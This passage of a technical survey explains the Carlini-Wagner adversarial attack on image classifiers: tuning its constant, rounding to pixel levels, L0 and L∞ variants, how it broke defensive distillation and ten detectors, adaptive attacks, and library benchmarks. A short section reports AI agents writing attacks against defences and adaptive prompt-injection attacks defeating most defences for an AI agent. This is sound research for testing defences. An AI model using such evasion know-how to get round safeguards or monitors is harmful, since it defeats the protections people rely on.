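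Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works, so that gradient descent reduces the distance and the loss together. The resulting distance was within 5% of the distance found with the best c for each image in 70% of cases, and within 30% of it in 98% of cases. Carlini's L2 code keeps the closest successful example from all the values of c it tries, which recovers part of the difference without extra computation.

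Binary search also assumes that if one c succeeds, every larger one does too. That holds in the two-pixel example, but a descent on a real network can get stuck at one value of c and succeed at a smaller one. Running too few steps causes a similar error. With c = 0.0508, the two-pixel objective pulls the image towards d = 0.1016, barely past the boundary, and plain gradient descent slows down as it approaches that point. If the run ends before the image crosses the boundary, the search records a failure and tries larger values of c than it needs.

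The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests fixing c in advance to speed up the attack, but different images need different constants. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) plots the constants that the C&W attack found for MNIST. They varied from image to image and were often higher for adversarially trained networks, so a constant tuned on an undefended network may be too small for a defended one.

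Zhang and colleagues tested a fixed c. They gave the untargeted attack 100 gradient computations per image, used either for 20 steps at each of five values of c or for 100 steps at a single tuned value. The distances are averages over successful attacks, after rounding.

| | Five values of c, 20 steps each | One value of c, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% success, distance 1.94 | 98% success, distance 1.90 |
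| CIFAR-10 | 99% success, distance 0.56 | 87% success, distance 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 100% success, distance 1.70 | 97% success, distance 2.57 |

On MNIST, using a single value of c and searching for c on each image gave nearly equal results. On CIFAR-10, the single value gave a much lower average distance, but it failed on 13% of the images, which were probably among the harder ones. On ImageNet, it gave a higher average distance and failed more often, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that no single value works for all the images there. A fixed c may be enough for a quick first look at a small dataset, but anyone who reports distances should search for c on each image.

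### Restarting from nearby points

Gradient descent can end in a local minimum, where every small step makes the objective worse even though a closer adversarial example exists elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner reduce this risk by running the descent for a fixed number of steps from each of several random starting points. They draw these points uniformly from a ball around the original image whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

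In 784 dimensions, more than 99.9% of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 1% of its radius, so nearly all of these starting points are about as far from the original image as the best adversarial example. They lie in random directions, though, and moving in a random direction usually has little effect on the label. The restarts mainly let the descent approach the boundary from different sides.

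The alternative is to run a single descent from the original image for each c. Carlini's L2 code does this, and it omits steps 4 and 5 of the published procedure.

### Rounding to 256 levels

The search lets each pixel value be any real number from 0 to 1, but an image file usually stores a whole number from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner ignore this during the descent and then round 255 · x′ to the nearest whole number. If rounding makes the attack fail, they run a greedy search over valid images, changing one pixel value at a time. They report that this repair never failed and that all their success rates include the rounding step.

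The two-pixel image (0.6, 0.4) is (153, 102) in whole levels. If the search stops at (0.501, 0.502), just inside the target class, multiplying by 255 gives 127.8 and 128.0. Both round to 128, so the logits are tied and the attack fails. Lowering the first pixel by one level gives (127, 128), which the classifier labels class 2. Each pixel is now 26 levels from its original value, and the L2 distance is 0.144. No valid image in the target class is closer, so the true minimum here is 0.144, compared with 0.141 in the continuous problem.

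Rounding matters more when the attack spreads its changes more thinly. The finished attack's average L2 distance for random targets was 1.76 on MNIST, 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet. If the changes were spread evenly over every value in the image, each value would change by about 16 levels on MNIST, 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.47 on ImageNet. Rounding removes any change smaller than half a level, so an evenly spread perturbation of average size on ImageNet would vanish. Real perturbations are uneven, so parts of them survive, but often not enough for the attack to succeed.

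Carlini and Wagner wrote that rounding slightly degrades an adversarial example. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) found a far larger effect in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*. With its default settings, the public L2 code succeeded on all 100 ImageNet images they tested before rounding, but on only 10% afterwards. DeepFool, another attack that makes very small changes, fell from 100% to 23%. FGSM changes each value by a large fixed amount, and its success rate on MNIST fell only from 98.61% to 98.58%.

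This does not contradict Carlini and Wagner's results, which came from the full procedure with the repair. Carlini gave Bu and colleagues a version of the code that included the greedy search. When they tried it on MNIST, it greatly improved the success rate after rounding without increasing the distance. Raising κ also helped, because an image further inside the target class can better withstand rounding, but it made the perturbation larger or the attack slower. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, recorded 100% success after rounding on ImageNet with their five values of c. Their attack was untargeted and their searches were short, so the searches probably stopped at larger perturbations that rounding could not erase.

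Rounding during the search can work better than rounding at the end, because later steps can correct the errors that rounding introduces. Zhang and colleagues measured this on their own attack, boundary projection, which moves along the boundary instead of back and forth across it. With 100 steps on ImageNet, its average distance was 1.43 when it rounded only at the end and 0.32 when it rounded at every step. Adjusting the length of each step to allow for rounding lowered the distance to 0.28.

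### The L0 version

L0 counts changed pixels. A change of any size to a pixel adds one to the count, so L0 has no gradient that gradient descent can use. Carlini and Wagner instead use the L2 attack to eliminate pixels from the set that may change.

1. Allow every pixel to change.
2. Run the L2 attack on the allowed pixels, starting with a very small c, such as 0.0001, and doubling it until the attack succeeds.
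3. Estimate how much each pixel contributed by multiplying its change, δᵢ, by the gradient of the loss for that pixel, gᵢ.
4. Freeze the pixel that contributed least at its original value, and return to step 2.
5. When the L2 attack can no longer succeed, even with a huge c such as 10¹⁰, return the last adversarial example.

Each round starts from the previous round's solution, which is usually close to the new one, so it needs far fewer steps than a fresh start. Step 3 uses the gradient because a pixel can change a lot and still have little effect on the logits. When Carlini and Wagner instead froze the pixel with the smallest change, the attack ended up changing 1.5 times as many pixels.

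The paper's formula for step 4, which picks the pixel with the smallest gᵢ · δᵢ, cannot be right as written. A helpful change lowers the loss, so its product is negative, and the formula would pick the most useful pixel. Carlini's L0 code uses the absolute values of both factors, which gives the intended order. It also freezes several pixels per round when their contributions are small, up to about 0.3 times the square root of the number of pixels changed. Even this was too slow for speech recordings, according to a comment in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_l0* (Villalba, 2020), which freezes samples in larger groups.

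In the two-pixel example, again counting ties as successes, the attack doubles c until it first succeeds at c = 0.0512, with both pixels changed by 0.1. The pixels contribute equally, so the attack can freeze either one; we freeze the second. The first pixel must now fall by 0.2 on its own, and the objective is d² + c · max(0.8 − 4d, 0). Its minimum is still at d = 2c until the margin reaches zero, so the attack succeeds only if c is at least 0.1. It fails at 0.0512 and succeeds at 0.1024. Freezing the first pixel as well would leave nothing to change, so the attack returns the image (0.4, 0.4). The L0 distance has fallen from 2 to 1, but the L2 distance has risen from 0.141 to 0.2.

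The result is minimal only in the sense that the attack cannot freeze another pixel and still succeed. The attack might miss a smaller, quite different set of pixels that would also work, because it never unfreezes a pixel and so cannot undo an early mistake.

### The L∞ version

L∞ does have a gradient almost everywhere, but not a useful one. Minimising c · f(x + δ) plus the largest change penalises only one pixel at a time. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. On each step, the loss pushes both outwards by 0.01, and the distance term pulls only the larger one back by 0.02. After one step the changes are 0.49 and 0.50, and after two they are 0.50 and 0.49 again. The search goes back and forth without making progress, and Carlini and Wagner got very poor results this way. (An L∞ attack in a robustness toolkit by Baidu (2019) still uses the plain largest change.)

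They fixed this by penalising every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0).

With τ = 0.45, the distance term pulls both pixels back by 0.02 on each step, and they decrease together, to 0.49 and 0.48, then to 0.48 and 0.47. The term does not penalize changes below τ, so the attack can make any number of them. This suits a distance that depends only on the largest change.

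The threshold τ starts at 1. If the attack finds an adversarial example with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that example. If it cannot, it stops. As in the L0 version, c starts low and doubles after each failure. The formula above uses |δᵢ|, as does code such as *attack_cw.py*. The paper's formula has δᵢ, which would leave a darkened pixel unpenalised. To speed up the search, *attack_cw.py* also lowers τ to the largest change in the example it has just found before multiplying by 0.9. It stops once τ is down to 1/256, roughly one pixel level.

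Because τ shrinks in steps of 10%, the result can be up to about 10% above the smallest distance the attack could have reached. In the two-pixel example, the smallest possible L∞ distance is 0.1. After 21 reductions τ is 0.109, which is still achievable. The next reduction lowers τ to 0.098, below that minimum, so the attack stops with a largest change between 0.1 and 0.109.

### The distances reported in 2016

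Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with the best earlier ones on undefended networks, using 1,000 images from each dataset. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is a targeted L0 attack. It uses gradients to pick the pair of pixels that best raises the target's score relative to the other classes, changes them, and repeats with another pair. The C&W L0 attack instead starts with every pixel available to change and removes pixels from that set. DeepFool is an untargeted L2 attack that treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest boundary under that assumption, and repeats until the label changes. Iterative gradient sign is Kurakin and colleagues' repeated version of FGSM. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε at which it worked.

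Each cell below gives the mean distances for the easiest target class, a random one and the hardest. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner approximated the easiest and hardest targets by sampling 100 classes at random.

| Distance | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | C&W | 8.5 / 16 / 33 | 5.9 / 13 / 24 | 48 / 410 / 5,200 |
| L0 | JSMA, better of two versions | 17 / 45 / 100 | 20 / 58 / 150 | could not run |
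| L2 | C&W | 1.36 / 1.76 / 2.60 | 0.17 / 0.33 / 0.51 | 0.32 / 0.96 / 2.22 |
| L2 | DeepFool (untargeted only) | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| L∞ | C&W | 0.13 / 0.16 / 0.23 | 0.0092 / 0.013 / 0.019 | 0.004 / 0.006 / 0.01 |
| L∞ | Iterative gradient sign | 0.14 / 0.19 / 0.26 | 0.0078 / 0.014 / 0.023 | 0.004 / 0.01 / 0.03 |

The C&W attacks succeeded every time. So did the others in the table, except iterative gradient sign on ImageNet, which reached 99% with random targets and 98% with the hardest targets. Single-step FGSM did much worse. With random targets, it succeeded on 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images.

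The improvement was large for L0 and L2. With random targets, JSMA changed about three to four times as many pixels as the C&W attack, and it could not run on ImageNet because searching over every pair of pixels would take about 2³⁶ operations per step. DeepFool's distances were 1.6 to 5 times those of the C&W attack. The gains were smaller for L∞. On CIFAR-10 with the easiest target, iterative gradient sign found closer examples than the C&W attack, at a distance of 0.0078 against 0.0092, although Carlini and Wagner describe their attacks in the abstract as never worse than earlier ones.

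They also state that on ImageNet they could produce any chosen label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Their averages do not support this for every image and target. Flipping the lowest bit changes a value by one level, or 0.0039, and the mean for random targets was 0.006, about one and a half levels. Some images must therefore have needed a change of at least two levels, which is still far too small to see.

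Distances on different datasets are hard to compare because the images differ in size. The 410 pixels changed for a random ImageNet target are about 0.5% of the image, while the 16 changed for MNIST are 2%. The CIFAR-10 averages for the easiest target may also be misleadingly low, because the classifier was only 80% accurate and an image it already gets wrong needs no change.

Carlini and Wagner also started from completely black and completely white images and made the MNIST classifier label them as each of the ten digits. The JSMA paper had reported the same experiment from a blank image, and a person could clearly recognise several of the target digits. None were recognisable with the stronger C&W attacks, so the shapes JSMA produced were no evidence that the classifier needed them to assign those labels.

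These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because newer attacks can get closer to the original image with less computation. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, with 100 gradient computations per image and rounded outputs, the untargeted C&W attack reached an average distance of 1.70. Decoupling direction and norm, which shortens the perturbation after each success and lengthens it after each failure, averaged 0.43, and boundary projection averaged 0.28. The C&W attack normally runs for thousands of steps, so the small budget put it at a disadvantage, and the comparison is better evidence of efficiency than of how close each attack can eventually get.

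## Testing a defended classifier: the case of defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner built their attack partly to test defensive distillation, a defence that seemed to stop existing attacks almost completely. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that distillation cut the success rate of a targeted attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The networks' accuracy on unmodified images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

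### How defensive distillation works

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network by training a smaller one to copy its output probabilities. The defensive version uses two networks of the same size and adds a temperature, T, to the softmax:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ / T) / (sum over j of exp(Z(x)ⱼ / T)).

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and a higher temperature evens out the probabilities. The logits (12, 2, 0) give the first class a probability of 0.99995 at T = 1 but 0.60 at T = 10. The defence has four steps.

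1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the normal labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These are the soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, still at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

A soft label, which might be 60% seven and 40% one for a badly written 7, carries more information than a hard one. Papernot and colleagues argued that such labels keep the second network from becoming overconfident. They also showed that if the logits stay fixed, raising T makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input. They expected the trained weights to keep this low sensitivity after T returned to 1, although they said the idea needed further formal analysis. In their experiments the gradients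 shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰, and they attributed the defence's success to this reduction.

Their test used a single attack, JSMA. They took 100 images from each dataset and tried to make the classifier assign each image to each of the nine wrong classes, changing at most 112 input values per attempt.

### Why the earlier attacks failed

Training at temperature T = 100 divides every logit by 100 before the softmax, and the network compensates by learning larger logits. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits summed to an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100.

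Suppose an ordinary network gives an image the logits (12, 2, 0). A distilled network with logits of (1200, 200, 0) gives the same probabilities at a training temperature of T = 100. At T = 1, the second class has a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradients of the probabilities also round to zero. Even a gap of about 69 between the top two logits is enough to shrink the softmax's slope to 10⁻³⁰. But if all the distilled network's logits are 100 times larger than the ordinary network's, every adversarial example for the ordinary network also fools the distilled one. A real distilled network is not an exact scaled copy, but the example shows how gradients can vanish without any gain in robustness.

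Carlini and Wagner explained how this defeated each of the earlier attacks. L-BFGS and DeepFool failed because they had no gradient to follow. L-BFGS worked again when Carlini and Wagner gave it a loss based on logits, and they note that dividing the logits by T before the softmax would also have fixed it. The version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues used relies on the softmax outputs, so it failed in the same way.

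Another version of JSMA uses the logits but still failed. It treats changes in all logits as equally important, so it rejects a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class's probability stays near zero. Distillation makes such irrelevant changes about 100 times larger.

FGSM is the one attack whose failure Carlini and Wagner could not explain. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) had reported that distillation also stops FGSM, and it still did after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T.

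Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later named the general problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). A defence has obfuscated gradients if it makes gradient-based attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three forms of obfuscated gradients. Gradients can be missing or wrong because a step has no derivative or is numerically unstable, they can be random because the defence is random, or they can vanish or explode in a very long chain of computations. Distillation is closest to the case of numerical instability.

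### Attacking the distilled network directly

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) first broke the defense by modifying an existing attack. They shrank the inputs to the softmax and made two other minor changes. The modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. These figures are close to the 97% and 4.02% that Papernot and colleagues quote for JSMA on undefended MNIST networks.

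The C&W attack needed no modification because its loss uses logits and it searches for a suitable c. It succeeded on every image under all three distances. The table gives the mean distances for random target classes.

| Distance | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

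Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This fairly describes the MNIST results, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 distance rose by about 80% and the L∞ distance by nearly as much. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 distance of 0.60 changes each color value by fewer than three of its 256 levels, so the perturbations are still tiny.

Papernot and colleagues had also reported that an attacker had to change 1.55% of an MNIST image's pixels before distillation and 14.08% after it. The C&W L0 attack needed to change only 36 pixels, or 4.6%, even for the hardest target class. The 14.08% figure measured how badly JSMA performed on the distilled network.

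The best evidence that distillation had only disabled the old attacks comes from varying the temperature, T. In the original work on distillation, JSMA's success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner trained their own networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and saw the same decline with JSMA. With their L2 attack, however, there was almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the mean distance from the original images to the adversarial ones.

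### Transferring examples from an undefended network

Carlini and Wagner's second test of distillation used transferred adversarial examples. They generated the examples on an undefended MNIST network at increasing values of the confidence κ and tried them on a network distilled at T = 100.

The transfer rate between two undefended networks was close to 100% at κ = 20. When the target was the distilled network, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. The two values are comparable because the examples came from an undefended network in both cases, so κ was measured in the units of that network's logits. Distillation therefore made transfer somewhat harder but did not prevent it.

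Carlini and Wagner ask anyone who proposes a defence to test the defended network directly against a strong attack, at minimum the L2 version of their own, and to show that high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended network fail to transfer to it. The transfer test needs no gradient from the defended network, so a defence cannot pass it merely by hiding gradients. Passing it doesn't establish robustness, however, because examples made specifically for the defended network may still work.

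In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), two of the defence's inventors accepted that attackers could evade it and proposed a variant to address both failures.

### Ten detectors, and an attack adapted to each

By 2017 many researchers had switched from trying to label adversarial examples correctly to trying to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. An unaware attacker doesn't know a detector exists and makes C&W examples on the undefended classifier. A fully informed attacker has the detector's weights and attacks the classifier and detector together. A partly informed attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but doesn't have its weights, so has to train a substitute.

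The table shows how six of the detectors performed against the unaware attacker and how much more the fully informed attacker had to change the image.

| Detector | Unaware C&W attack | Mean L2 distance, undefended → fully informed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier, MNIST | 98.5% caught | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate network that sees the image, MNIST | 98% caught | 2.05 → 2.31 |
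| Network that sees hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 81% caught, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer, MNIST | detected | 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Disagreement under random dropout, MNIST | 75% caught | 2.05 → 3.68 |
| Blurring the image before classifying it, MNIST | 80% lost their wrong label | no increase |

Some of these detectors worked very well against the unaware attacker, but every one failed against the informed attacker. Carlini and Wagner broke two of them without changing their attack. The first adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier. The result is still a classifier, so they ran the ordinary C&W attack on it and succeeded every time. The second blurs the image by replacing each pixel with the average of a 3 by 3 block. A network can do this in an additional first layer, so they added that layer and attacked the whole network.

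A separate detector takes one more step. Let D(x) be the detector's output, which is positive when it flags an image. Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class, whose logit is

(D(x) + 1) · (the largest of the classifier's logits).

If the largest logit is 10 and D(x) is 0.5, the extra class gets 15, the highest score, so the combined function rejects the image. If D(x) is −0.2, the extra class gets 8 and the image keeps the classifier's label. The C&W attack can then aim for its target class as usual, and it succeeds only if the image both fools the classifier and passes the detector. Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because it is mostly linear, so a single c can work throughout the search.

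The dropout detector shows that an obvious adaptation may not be enough. Dropout switches off random parts of a network. The detector runs the network about 30 times with dropout on and rejects the image if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first used the same kind of combined function, and the detector still caught 60% of the results. The measure of variation came from probabilities instead of logits, so no value of c suited the whole search. They then fixed several random versions of the network and added up the C&W loss for all of them:

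ℓ′(x′) = ℓ₁(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) + … + ℓ_K(x′).

Every version assigns the target label to an image with a low total, so the outputs for that image hardly vary. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the detector had caught 95% of the examples from an attacker unaware of it, so a tester who ran only that test would have estimated the attack success rate at about 5%.

Dropout raised the distance between original and adversarial images on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, to 1.1, although the changes remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten defenses that they had not completely broken.

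Several detectors also depended on peculiarities of MNIST. One looked for unusual patterns in an image's principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most and least. It worked on MNIST because the border pixels of the digits are almost always black and the attack had changed them slightly. On CIFAR-10 it found no difference between adversarial and clean images. The detector based on similarity to training images did even worse on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial examples scored as more natural than the originals. Carlini and Wagner therefore advise testing on more than MNIST. They also advise reporting how many adversarial examples a detector catches when it wrongly rejects 1% of clean images, because a detector with a high detection rate is still useless if it also rejects many normal inputs.

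### Why a stock C&W attack is not enough

Most researchers accepted this advice, and by 2020 nearly all new defences were tested with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Many of the original tests had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

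Two of the thirteen defences show why the C&W attack can fail on a defence that is easy to break. One detector adds random noise to the image and checks how far the logits move. With a low κ, the C&W attack stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise moves the logits more than it would for a clean image. PGD pushes so far into the wrong class that its examples are more stable than clean images, so the detector can spot them too. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a clean image from another class and searched for a perturbation that reproduced its logits. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, this cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17%, and averaging over the random noise cut it to zero.

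The other detector accepts an image only if random noise doesn't change its label but a small adversarial perturbation can. Clean images usually meet both conditions. A low-κ example tends to fail the noise test, while a high-κ example fails the second test because it lies too far from the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues made a high-confidence example, then searched along the line between it and the original image for a point that passed both tests. Accuracy fell below 1%, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples.

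Sometimes the standard attack is enough, provided that it is run against the whole defence. A third defence compressed each image to limit the effect of L0 attacks. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the compression in a differentiable form and ran the C&W L0 attack on the complete defence. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 they cite for an undefended network.

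Tramèr and colleagues state an informal rule that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Defensive distillation, for example, stopped JSMA but was not robust. A failed C&W attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the tester has also looked for the part of the defence that made it fail. They recommend using standard attacks only as a sanity check and keeping adaptive attacks as simple as possible. The choice of loss matters most, because a higher value should always mean a better attack. Several of the original tests used losses for which even a perfect optimiser could have failed to find an adversarial example.

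Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that the idea behind a defence may still have value after an attack disproves its claims. One defence, which averages predictions over mixtures of images, had a claimed accuracy of 57% under attack on CIFAR-10. Their attack reduced this to 43.9%, but the same network without the averaging had 42.5%, so the averaging may still provide a small gain.

### Recent defences and attacks written by AI agents

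Adversarial training is still the main defence that holds up against adaptive attacks. A review of past defences in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that it scales poorly to large models, does not carry over to other kinds of attack and lowers accuracy on clean images. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) proposes one of the more recent detectors, which rounds pixel values to nearby prime numbers under a secret key and compares the result with the network's internal features. The paper offers mathematical guarantees and reports strong results against adaptive attackers. Many of the thirteen defences had also passed their designers' own adaptive tests, so other researchers' attempts to break this one will be more informative.

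Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool could replace an attack designed by hand. AI agents have since weakened that claim, because an agent can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents succeed against 51 defences in their original research code and 24 that an online course had rewritten to be easy to study. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the rewritten defences but only 37% of those in their original code. Claude Opus 4, the strongest single model named in the paper, broke 79% and 30%.

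A defence counts as broken here if its accuracy under attack falls below half its accuracy on clean images, so some of the broken defences may still be slightly robust. The agents may also have seen published attacks on some of these defences during training. But in an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that even giving an agent the published attack did not help it much.

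In that earlier version, the agent had to run the defence, make it differentiable, try FGSM and then extend FGSM to a repeated attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on research code at the time, completed these steps for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences respectively. Much of the difficulty came from ordinary software problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the machine learning library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that it did not have. The agents also never found a way around obfuscated gradients that pointed in useless directions, the problem that distillation had posed in 2016.

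Those scores are from mid-2025 and probably understate what current agents can do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

Defences for language models have so far followed the same pattern as those for image classifiers. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests ten defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the documents or tool outputs that an AI agent reads. Five of the defences almost completely stopped a fixed set of attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. When the benchmark generated attacks adapted to each defence, only one of the five remained effective.

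## Telling a weak attack run from a robust classifier

A C&W attack can fail because of its code or settings, even when the classifier is not robust. If a paper reports that the attack succeeded on 61% of images, the reader needs to know whether the other 39% are hard to attack or the tester ran the attack badly. Comparisons between software libraries show that a badly run attack is often the cause.

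### How AttackBench scores an attack

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks under equal conditions. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, all untargeted, on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the output, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. An attack that uses one of each per step therefore gets 1,000 steps. AttackBench records the closest adversarial example that the attack comes across, even if the attack returns a different image.

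The benchmark's optimality score compares an attack with the best result that any attack found for each image:

score = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*).

Here ρ is the network's accuracy on unmodified images, and ε₀ is the smallest ε at which the best results leave no image correctly labelled. A is the area under the attack's robust-accuracy curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the same area for the best results. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%.

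If the network labels every unmodified image correctly, A is simply the mean distance, with every failure and every distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. In this invented example with five images, ε₀ is 1:

| | Distances | Success rate | A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all attacks | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 100% | 0.60 | 100% |
| Attack P | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 | 100% | 0.68 | 80% |
| Attack Q | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, failed | 80% | 0.60 | 100% |
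| Attack R | failed, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 80% | 0.76 | 60% |

P always succeeds but never finds the closest example. Q fails on the hardest image and loses no points, while R fails on the easiest image and loses 40. Readers therefore need to consider the score together with the success rate. A score of 100% means only that no other attack in the benchmark did better, so the attack may still have missed the true minimum.

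### The same attack in five libraries

Five public code libraries in the benchmark include the C&W L2 attack. The table shows how well their versions performed against an undefended CIFAR-10 network and one with a strong defence, adversarial training with augmented data.

| Library | Undefended: success | Undefended: score | Undefended: forward + backward passes | Defended: success | Defended: score |
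|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 100% | 96.0 | 999 + 999 | 99.9% | 94.4 |
| Foolbox | 100% | 95.8 | 780 + 780 | 100% | 94.4 |
| CleverHans | 100% | 95.5 | 1,000 + 1,000 | 99.2% | 95.5 |
| ART | 99.5% | 84.8 | 475 + 1,524 | 61.2% | 68.8 |
| TorchAttacks | 100% | 65.3 | 201 + 201 | 72.9% | 84.4 |

The choice of library mattered far more than the choice between C&W and a newer attack. On the undefended network, the best L2 attack scored 98.9, about three points above AdvLib's C&W, while the five versions of C&W differed by up to 31 points. On the defended network, ART's C&W found no adversarial example for 39% of the images under these conditions, while Foolbox's C&W found one for every image.

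Cinà and colleagues traced part of ART's problem to its code. The C&W loss is a difference between two logits, and ART computes the gradient of each logit separately, which takes two backward passes per step instead of one. That alone would cut the number of steps that fit within the 2,000-pass limit from 1,000 to about 667. ART's recorded counts show more than three backward passes for each forward pass, so something else probably adds passes too. The extra passes slow the attack without weakening it, so ART's version might do much better without the limit. TorchAttacks has a different problem. It seems to have stopped early, using only 402 of its 2,000 passes on the undefended network.

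The limit of 2,000 passes put every version of C&W at a disadvantage. Most versions take 10,000 steps by default and repeat the run for several values of c. Cinà and colleagues cut the step counts so that the whole attack, including the search for c, fit within the limit. The scores therefore come from short C&W runs, and full runs could find adversarial examples closer to the original inputs.

No library was reliable on every network. One of the five networks uses k-winners-take-all, a defence that makes gradients erratic by keeping only the largest values in each layer. On this network, the attack succeeded on 99.3% of images with Foolbox, 59.8% with CleverHans and 36.9% with ART. The network misclassifies about 34.5% of unmodified images, so ART's attack had almost no effect.

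The published scores are hard to interpret for attacks that mostly fail. On the undefended network, TorchAttacks' version of APGD, a newer form of PGD, made one forward pass and no backward passes. It succeeded on 5.2% of images, presumably ones the network already got wrong. Under the score's definition, it should have scored about zero, but the table lists 66.2. On the defended network, the same attack scored 70.9, higher than ART's C&W. For ART and TorchAttacks on the defended network, the success rates are better evidence than the scores.

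A perfect success rate can be equally misleading. On another defended network, AdvLib's L∞ version of C&W succeeded on every image but scored 0.6, because nearly all its examples were much further from the original images than the best ones.

### Signs of a bad run

Six problems account for many weak C&W results, and a tester can check for all of them.

| Problem | Sign | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Attack gets stuck | Success stays below 100% with no limit on distance | Check the gradients, then change the loss or starting point |
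| Too few steps | Doubling the steps raises success or shortens distances | Add steps until the results stop changing |
| Bad range for c | The chosen values pile up at one end of the range | Widen the range and try more values |
| Last image returned, not the best | An earlier step succeeded but the returned image fails or is further away | Store the closest success at every step |
| Probabilities used as logits | The outputs lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 | Remove the softmax |
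| Wrong input scaling | Accuracy on unmodified images drops inside the attack code | Put the scaling inside the network |

Carlini and colleagues suggest testing an attack with no limit on distance. Such an attack can always turn an image into a real picture of another class, so a success rate below 100% means the attack was applied incorrectly. The C&W attack has no distance limit, so its success rate only checks that it was applied correctly, and the result to report is the distance. The same reasoning limits how large that distance can plausibly be. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so a reported median above 9 must be wrong.

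Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this test and five others into automatic checks. They ran APGD without a distance limit on ten images for each of six published robust classifiers, and it failed on at least two images for every classifier. They call the evaluations of these classifiers unreliable. The failures show that the attack was getting stuck, but ten images per classifier are too few to show how much the reported robustness would fall under a better attack.

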